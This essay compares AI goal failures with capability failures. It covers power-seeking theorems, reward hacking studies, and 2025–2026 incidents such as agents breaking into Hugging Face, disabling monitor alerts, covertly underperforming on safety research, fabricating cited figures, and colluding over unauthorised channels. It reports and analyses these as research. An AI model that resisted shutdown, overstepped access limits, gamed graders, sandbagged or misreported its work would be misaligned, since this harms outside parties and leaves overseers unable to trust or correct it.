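The model was still rewarded for fluent text, but now it was also rewarded for whatever the labelers disliked. The labelers were following instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent.

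OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Gibberish would have been a capability failure, useless but harmless. The bug produced text that could have upset readers if anyone had released it, because the model kept one skill, the ability to write coherent text. With the signs correct and 5,000 human comparisons, the same method produced continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

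The reward model's accuracy made the outcome worse, because training used accurate information about people's preferences to produce text that violated them. If the team was still collecting ratings during the run, each low rating for explicit text would have made the reward model better at recognizing such text, and the reversed sign would have rewarded the language model for producing it.

The episode is weaker evidence about how visible a wrong goal is. Anyone who read the output could tell something was wrong, but the researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have allowed a labeler to halt the run. The only actual harm was one wasted training run, and a bug that produced gibberish would have wasted it too. An exactly reversed goal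 is also as extreme a case as the anti-expert was.

### Steps that serve almost any goal

GPT-2 could only write text, so it could not interfere with the researchers when they woke up. Arguments about more capable systems often depend on instrumental competence, meaning skill at steps useful for almost any goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea with a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take great care, the robot will resist being switched off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these tendencies. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explains that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off.

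*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) made the claim more general. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The paper's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If both theses are right, greater intelligence will not by itself correct a wrong goal, and it will make the system better at protecting that goal from change.

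These arguments explain what a system has reason to do, but not whether it can do it. The CoinRun agent could have "benefited" from longer episodes, but it had no information about the researchers who ended them and no way to stop them. It lacked what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. This includes knowing that one is a machine learning system, what behaviour supervisors are looking for, and how they are likely to respond. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions testing this kind of knowledge, although answering such questions is easier than acting on the answers.

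The goal also has to extend far enough into the future. A robot whose only goal is to win the current game loses nothing if its owner switches it off afterwards. Instrumental competence also serves good goals. A delivery robot that recharges before its battery runs out is protecting its own operation, as its owner wants.

When a system has a wrong goal, instrumental competence makes it more harmful in several of the ways compared earlier. The system prolongs the harm by staying in operation, extends its reach by gaining access to other machines, and prevents correction by protecting its goal from change.

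### Counting outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked whether it depends on imagining machines with human instincts, and concluded that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment, in particular from how many outcomes each choice leaves open.

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it move to any one of three others and remain there. Its goal gives each of the four outcomes a value. If we draw these values independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that always goes to its best outcome has a three in four chance of staying on.

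The theorem does not require a random draw. Any four different values, say 10, 7, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. The 10 falls on the switched-off outcome in 6 of them and on one of the other outcomes in 18. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a goal, and "most" in their theorems means that one side wins or ties the vote.

They proved similar results for much larger environments, including ones where actions have uncertain effects. The main condition, in the wording of *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that the region one choice leads to "contains a copy" of the region the other leads to. In the small case, any one of the three outcomes can serve as the copy of being off. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of lasting states.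 The best policy is therefore to avoid dying for most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, they measure it as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward under a given goal, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot influence. E averages over goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, because it has only one possible outcome, which is worth 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose freely between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, and with three outcomes its power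 is 3/4.

The tendency to avoid shutdown applies most clearly to agents that care about their average reward over the long run. If an agent cares only about the next step, and each choice leads to a single next state, all choices are equally likely to be best. Turner and colleagues also constructed an environment where gaining power takes so long that it is not worthwhile for most goals.

The result is also less specific to shutdown than it sounds. By the same counting, a robot in a room tends not to stay in any one spot forever. The answer therefore depends on how a model divides up the world. If switching the robot off could leave it in any of three parking places, and its goal could value those places differently, there would be three outcomes with the robot off and three with it on, and the odds would again be even.

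A preference for keeping options open is not always dangerous. Turner and colleagues suggest that it would lead most agents to avoid smashing a vase, because the damage can't be undone. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands when an agent that seeks power also takes it from other agents.

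### Do trained systems behave like this?

Turner and colleagues accept the objection that a trained system is not an optimal agent with a random goal. Even systems that outperform people rarely find the best possible policy in complicated environments, and developers usually try to specify a good reward, so some goals are much more likely than others.

The first half of the objection has a fairly good reply. A system doesn't have to optimize perfectly, as long as it pursues its objective to some extent. In the small case, an agent that picks its best outcome 80% of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin between off and on, would still stay on 70% of the time. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), related work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli covers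 a broad class of decision-makers that someone can redirect by changing their objective.

The second half is harder to answer because a count of rearrangements treats them all as equally likely, while training selects for particular ones. The wrong goals in the game experiments were closely related to the reward, such as reaching the end of the level or collecting keys, rather than random preferences over possible outcomes.

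Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offered a partial reply in 2023. Training limits an agent's goal only through the situations it includes, so many goals fit the same training record. These goals can differ on outcomes the agent has never encountered. Krakovna and Kramár argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where shutdown is possible. Clark points out that their argument is analytic rather than experimental, and that it assumes the agent acquires some goal consistent with its training. Krakovna and Kramár also say little about how training affects the agent's goal in situations it didn't include. If developers often reward a system for stopping when told to, it may learn a general habit of stopping.

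In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds the thesis weaker than Bostrom claims. He derives biases toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and keep more choices available later. But he finds no bias toward survival, and concludes that we should not consider such an agent more likely than not to act to preserve itself. The parking example suggests how slightly different lists of outcomes can produce such different answers.

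Clark replies that the problem does not depend on a distribution over goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, switching the system off early makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. This is a more careful form of Omohundro's argument, and it seems right for an agent that has a settled goal and does not expect its overseers' corrections to help it pursue that goal. But an agent that is unsure what it should be doing may prefer to let people switch it off. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled goals are, and that an incentive of unknown strength is not enough to predict what a system will do.

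The theorems are therefore good evidence that resisting shutdown does not require a survival instinct, but they don't predict how often a trained system will resist. They also give a reason to think that a misdirected system could keep pursuing the wrong goal for a long time, though they don't estimate how long.

### Putting numbers on the comparison

A rough estimate of the annual harm from a type of failure is the number of failures per year times the harm each does per hour times the number of hours it lasts. If a system malfunctions ten times a year, and each malfunction does 1 unit of harm per hour for an hour, the annual harm is 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 units. If the same system pursues a wrong goal once every ten years, and does 5 units of harm per hour for 200 hours before anyone stops it, the annual harm averages 0.1 × 5 × 200 = 100 units. That is ten times the harm from malfunctions, even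 though malfunctions happen a hundred times as often.

The figures are invented, so the last column shows how far each would have to move to change the ranking. It gives the value at which the two kinds of failure do equal harm if everything else stays the same.

| Input | Assumed value | Value at which harm is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions per year | 10 | 100 |
| Harm per hour of malfunction | 1 | 10 |
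| Hours per malfunction | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong-goal episodes per year | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Harm per hour of wrong goal | 5 | 0.5 |
| Hours per wrong-goal episode | 200 | 20 |

A single input would have to change tenfold to make the two totals equal, but smaller changes in two inputs are enough. If episodes came once every 30 years and overseers stopped them after 60 hours, both totals would be 10. Nobody knows such figures to within a factor of three for a new kind of system, so a calculation like this can't show which failure is worse in general.

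It does show why the length of an episode matters. Overseers who noticed the problem within a day would remove most of the difference, even if wrong goals were as common and harmful as before. Instrumental competence increases the difference. Suppose the system gains resources over time, so that the harm per hour starts at 5 units and rises by 5 every 50 hours. Over 200 hours, the total is 2,500 units instead of 1,000. Stopping the system halfway would then prevent 70% of the harm instead of half.

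Operators learn little about the rarer failure from experience. In a decade, they would see about 100 malfunctions. If wrong-goal episodes occur at random, on average once in ten years, the operators would have a 37% chance of seeing none, and might reasonably put all their effort into preventing malfunctions. But anyone can make an imaginary disaster dominate the total estimated harm by assuming it would be severe enough. The estimate of one episode in ten years therefore needs its own evidence, from tests or similar systems, before it should outweigh a hundred recorded malfunctions.

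### Crashed machines and wrong messages

Computer scientists have proved exact results that compare silent failures with active ones. Groups of computers often have to agree on something, such as the order of payments in a shared ledger, even if some of them fail. In the model known as partial synchrony, messages may take arbitrarily long at first, so for a while no computer can tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. The group needs at least 2f + 1 members to tolerate f crashed computers, and at least 3f + 1 to tolerate f computers that keep running and may send any wrong messages.

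With n computers, of which f may be silent, the system must be able to decide after hearing from n − f. Any two sets of that size share at least n − 2f members. If failures are only crashes, one shared member is enough to keep two decisions consistent, which requires n − 2f ≥ 1. If failed computers can send wrong messages, up to f of the shared members might send the two sets different messages, so at least one more must be reliable, which requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1.

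| Failures to tolerate | Computers needed for crashes | Computers needed for wrong messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 21 | 31 |

The analogy supports a modest conclusion. A working component with the wrong behaviour is harder to guard against than one that has stopped working, because other components act on what it sends. But guarding against it takes only about 50% more computers, and the proof allows for the worst possible messages, including ones a clever attacker might choose, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal would rarely be that hostile.

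The analogy is also too optimistic because adding computers helps only while most of them work correctly. Copies of one AI model share its training, so if the model has learned a wrong goal, every copy has probably learned it too, and a vote among them would confirm the mistake.

### When stopping is the worse failure

Some systems prevent a harm that would begin as soon as they stopped working. Certain fighter aircraft are unstable by design and stay controllable only because a computer constantly adjusts their control surfaces. If the computer stops, the pilot may lose control almost at once, whereas if it skilfully keeps the aircraft on the wrong heading, the pilot has time to notice the error and turn.

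Similarly, a patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator may suffer brain damage within minutes if it stops, while a ventilator that steadily delivers slightly too little air does its harm more slowly. Suppose a stoppage does 600 units of harm per hour and lasts six minutes, and the wrong setting does 2 units per hour for ten hours. The stoppage does 60 units of harm in total and the wrong setting does 20, even though the wrong setting lasts a hundred times as long.

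Despite these two examples, a wrong goal can still be dangerous. An autopilot that descends smoothly into a hillside because of a false altitude reading does more harm than one that switches itself off and hands control to an alert pilot. Which failure is worse depends on how far the wrong goal is from the right one and on who can take over.

When people depend on a system, its wrong goals are also harder to deal with, because switching it off causes harm. A good backup helps both when the system fails and when people need to switch it off. If a hospital keeps a hand-operated pump beside every bed, a stopped ventilator is less dangerous, and a nurse can safely disconnect one that is running at the wrong setting.

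## Reward hacking and incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The ventilator figures are invented, but since 2025 AI developers have seen real cases of capable models pursuing the wrong thing. They produced some of these cases on purpose, by training models on bad examples or flawed tasks, and learned of others only after a model had broken into another company's systems.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

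In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took language models already trained to behave well and trained them a little more on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

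The effect did not appear in two control groups. One received extra training on secure code, so more coding practice was not the cause. The other was trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves. The affected models seem to have learned something from the context, perhaps that the assistant in the examples was willing to harm the person it was helping.

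A model that writes a fluent, toxic answer has kept its command of language, so this was not a general breakdown. But fluency is weak evidence that the model can still solve equations or write good programs. Checking that requires ordinary skill tests before and after the extra training. If those scores fell too, part of the change would be a capability failure. The models also may not have gained a new goal. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, which could produce the same answers.

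### Learning to cheat in training

Betley and colleagues supplied the bad examples themselves. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied whether a model could acquire a similar problem by cheating during reinforcement learning. They introduced the model to possible cheats either by describing them in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents about them. Then they trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process, choosing tasks with tests a model could pass by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, for example by trying to sabotage research code.

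Preventing the cheating was an effective remedy, and so was safety training on a wider range of tasks. Safety training that used only chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, also worked. The model still learned to cheat, but most of its misbehaviour elsewhere disappeared.

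This fits the result with the educational code. In both experiments, a model learned to do something normally wrong, and the damage to its other behaviour depended on whether the context made that action wrong. But outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly because they lack its model weights and the details of its training process.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at the same company, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew to be hackable, all taken from real training runs. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what a company might produce if it did not try hard to prevent reward hacking.

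In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus left its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' infrastructure to get an answer key. It did so even after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Its reasoning was strongly preoccupied with getting a high score. When a test had no obvious grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the model appeared well behaved.

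Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task at hand. Omohundro's argument about self-preservation applies only weakly to a goal that ends with the task. Such a goal was still enough to motivate break-ins and theft, because both can help with a single task.

OpenAI uses a similar term, reward-seeking, for a model that represents its grader and adapts to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other objective. Hacker-Opus behaved well without a grader, which fits the first kind better, but a model with a hidden objective might also behave well whenever it had nothing to gain from misbehaving.

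The checkpoint from which Qi and colleagues started never carried out unauthorized attacks, so they tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to recent real incidents. But unlike Hacker-Opus, that checkpoint had neither learned to cheat nor gone through the additional reinforcement learning. Comparing only these two models therefore cannot separate the effect of the cheating from the effect of long training to finish difficult tasks by any means. A model given the same amount of training on sound tasks would be a better comparison.

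Qi and colleagues also warn that ordinary behavioural tests would barely have revealed the problem. The wrong goal did not show in tests without a grader to please, much as the CoinRun agent's wrong goal did not show in its training levels.

### Measuring skill when a model cheats

Cheating also makes a model's skill hard to measure. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. The evaluation uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to the news site Transformer in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026).

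METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how it scored the cheating attempts.

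| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves six and fails six without cheating, and cheats on the other eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if those eight attempts are left out.

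To measure the model's real skill, we would need to know how many of those eight tasks it could have solved honestly. The first method assumes none, so it counts a wrong aim as a lack of ability. The second either assumes all of them or treats finding loopholes as the skill the task is meant to measure. The third assumes that the model would have done as well on these tasks as on the others, which is too generous if it cheats mostly when it is stuck but may be about right if it cheats whenever a loophole is easy to find.

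To settle this, someone has to run the tasks again after closing the loopholes or giving the model a clear reason not to use them. Rescoring the same attempts isn't enough. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so changing the wording might recover some of the missing information. This would amount to applying Shah and colleagues' test of capability.

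METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores. Its communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect this, it could probably detect worse tendencies too. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes progress hard to recognize. Ngo and colleagues saw the same difficulty with repeated penalties.

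### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two long accounts appeared on August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

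OpenAI tested how good its models were at cyberattacks to decide what safeguards they needed. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a specified security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some tasks are impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that agents cannot exploit about 30–40% of the target programs through the intended flaw.

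The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some got around both restrictions and began exchanging messages through a shared system not meant for this. About 1,200 agents eventually took part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

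Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. But according to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make a dishonest solution pass as an honest one. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Early reports, including Fortune's in July 2026, had instead described the agents as looking for answers to the test. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

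The agents were mistaken about the scorer. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version checked only the flag, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage, but the people who handled it did not know about the message board or did not recognize its importance. CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings (2026) dates the behaviour to more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

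The main part of the attack began on July 11. It slowed early the next day, when many of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On July 19, a security alert at OpenAI led to an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

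By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its internal messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. Some had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Between July 13 and 19, agents also gained full control of a research computing cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. California said in a lawsuit filed in November that the attack lasted two and a half days and the clean-up at Hugging Face took two weeks, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), a Czech news report.

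The independent account also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside review to the days around the attack. The counts of agents and messages are based on extensive records and are fairly reliable, but the descriptions of the agents' motives are less certain.

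### What failing the test would have cost

If the agents with impossible tasks had given up, each would have scored zero on a task that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI would have lost the computing time but gained an accurate result, since the test was meant to find out what its models could and could not do. The same would be true if an agent had crashed or got stuck in a loop. Hugging Face would not have been involved in any of these cases.

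In this case, the agents' skills caused the goal failure to fall far below the baseline. An agent that tried to fool the scorer but couldn't find security flaws would have wasted its time. Most reward hacks that OpenAI sees are simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website. The agents also got further by working together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

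But a lack of knowledge also contributed to the harm. If the agents had understood the scorer correctly, those with a flag could have submitted it and stopped. The inflated score would have harmed OpenAI by misleading it about its model's abilities, but the agents would have had no reason to attack anyone for clues about the scorer. Unlike the delivery robot with its better map, these agents could have used better knowledge to pursue the same wrong goal with much less harm.

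The comparison is also easier than most because ExploitGym is a test. Nobody depends on an agent to succeed at it, so almost nothing is lost if the agent stops.

### Why the agents did it

Badly specified rewards in earlier training are one possible explanation. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced them. It also found that an agent told to recreate a software package had copied the original instead and received a high reward. If training rewards such behaviour often enough, an agent that cheats on ExploitGym is doing what it learned to do. Hacker-Opus also attacked Hugging Face in a simulation of the incident, which supports this explanation. The task instructions are a less likely cause, because they clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that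 other approaches would fail.

The agents' cooperation looks more like goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains some models to split a task among several agents that communicate with each other, and it believes the unauthorized message boards grew out of this training. The models had learned to help other agents in situations where that was right, and they kept doing so in this one, where it was wrong. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover an attack on an outside company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued.

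Shah and colleagues' stricter definition requires that the system could have done the intended task, so it is hard to apply when the task is impossible. If the intended task was to retrieve the flag through the specified flaw, many of these agents weren't capable of it, and they failed at it before they did anything wrong. If the task was to try within the rules and stop if that didn't work, they could have done it. The second description is closer to what OpenAI wanted, and several agents showed that this was possible by recognizing the attack as unethical and declining to join.

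Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many realized that the attack was off limits, so poor judgment about limits does not fully explain why they took part. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against finding a solution. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents generally understood that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

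Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but an error in the setup had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model seems to have mistakenly believed that it had permission, a belief that better information could correct.

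Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from various points with stronger evidence that the environment was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

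An internal Anthropic model stopped attacking as soon as it identified its target as real. But when the researchers reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Finally, both companies ran these tests badly. OpenAI tested its models without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It later found that using ChatGPT's setup and system prompt could reduce how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned.

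This explains why the behaviour reached real companies and why nobody stopped it sooner, but not why the agents attempted the attack, because a missing safeguard does not give an agent a motive. The hundredfold drop suggests that the motive depended on context. Changing the setup and prompt does not retrain a model, so whatever disposed the agents to attack was not a fixed goal that they would pursue under all conditions.

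The evidence supports a combination of these explanations. Training had rewarded cheating and taught the agents to cooperate, the test contained tasks that invited cheating, and missing safeguards let it continue. Whatever the mix of causes, the incident is better described as a goal failure than as poor judgment, because hundreds of agents worked for days to fool a scorer. Poor judgment alone might have led an agent into one forbidden system.

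### Disclosures in the autumn of 2026

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), which introduced a procedure for publishing cases of misalignment, along with six reports. ITPro's summary of the reports, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026), describes two cases in which models altered summaries of their work, in one case to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users. In two others, agents shared information through channels they were not supposed to use.

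The remaining two incidents began with harmless requests. A model looking for a company's earnings figures found access keys online and used them without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the requested source. Another model had worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes, but the user wanted a source, so the model uploaded a file of its own and cited that. Instead of simply failing, both models used their skill to produce something that only looked like the requested answer. If they had said that they could not find a source, the user would have lost a little time, whereas a false figure with a citation could mislead anyone who relied on it.

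OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, was adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting nonexistent obstacles when they gave it safety research to do. They then built matched pairs of coding tasks that differed in how they described the purpose of the work. Zvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) that the model met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as improving capabilities.

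The comparison shows that the model could do better, so at least part of the shortfall came from something other than the lack of skill that the 10% alone would have suggested. The cause is uncertain. Marcus Williams, whom Zvi quotes, found no evidence of a deliberate strategy. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. This fits the finding that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Whether or not the model had a strategy, the harm came from a failure that looked like incompetence and so went unrecognized for longer than an open refusal would have.

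In October, OpenAI reported that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in a system that monitors them. Ghaffary (2026) notes in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company had no satisfying explanation. On November 18, OpenAI described an agent that wrote, but never ran, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that training meant to make models resist malicious instructions caused this behaviour.

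California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed two days before that disclosure, mentions at least 80 incidents. Inc. Russia reports that most of them had not been public before and that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. The state's account has not yet been tested at trial.

None of this shows how often such failures occur, and OpenAI says the same of its six reports, which describe individual cases. The company also chose which cases to publish, and its new procedure lets any employee propose one, so the number of reports could rise even if the models' behaviour stayed the same. Companies rarely report capability failures, such as an agent getting stuck on a coding task, because they are too ordinary to announce. As a result, almost all the failures in these disclosures involve wrong goals.

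The measured rate of harmful actions by Anthropic's models depends heavily on which runs are counted. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents involving seven runs of a model, or one run in 69 million. In a test that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Neither figure predicts what happens in ordinary use, because Claude probably had no opportunity to attack a real system in most of the transcripts, and the test consisted entirely of situations designed to provoke harmful actions.

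## Which kind of failure grows as systems improve

The total harm from goal failures depends on how often they occur. They will probably make up a larger share of all failures as skills improve if a system's goals can break while its skills stay intact. If goals and skills usually break down together, most failures will involve the loss of both, even in very capable systems. Researchers first argued about this largely by analogy with human evolution, and have since tried to measure it.

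### Why skills might hold up better than goals

Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that a system's skills will carry over to new situations better than the goals its designers tried to give it. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies whatever people are counting. He compares good capabilities to a well that a system can slide into from many starting points. The goal those capabilities serve is a "free parameter", because accurate thinking is useful for any goal. He sees no similar well that draws a system toward the goals people intended.

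If the delivery robot wrongly believes that a bridge is open, it will get stuck there whichever address it is heading for, and it can then correct its map. If its goal is wrong and it heads for the billing address, it will arrive without any trouble, and only someone who knows where the parcel should have gone can correct the goal.

Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system becomes very good at tasks far outside its training while its intended goals fail to carry over. He imagines an AI system trained in many games and simulations. It follows instructions, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. After the turn, it still avoids convincing itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, because it learned this as part of thinking accurately. But it no longer accepts being switched off, because it now understands that staying on serves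 its goal.

This last step relies on the disputed argument that most goals give a system a reason to stay in operation. Soares also writes that he is summarizing his view, not defending it in full. He does not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he expects that most of the evidence that could give advance warning has already appeared. He acknowledges that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late. His position also makes his prediction hard to test on existing systems.

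### The evolution analogy

Soares's main example is the human species. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, partly by giving them a taste for food and sex. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept these desires rather than adopting the goal of spreading their genes, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this happened for reasons that do not apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it disappears when they die. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting each generation teach the next. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people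 learn reaches their children, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

AI developers already spend most of their computing power on training one large model directly, so they have no bottleneck of that size left to remove. To reproduce the human case, they would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one billions of times more resources, and leave it unsupervised.

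Pope also denies that condom use is an example of a trained system's goal failing in a new situation. Each person learns from their own rewards and experiences during their lifetime, so an ancient human and a modern one are more like two separate training runs in different environments than like one system trained in one environment and then used in another.

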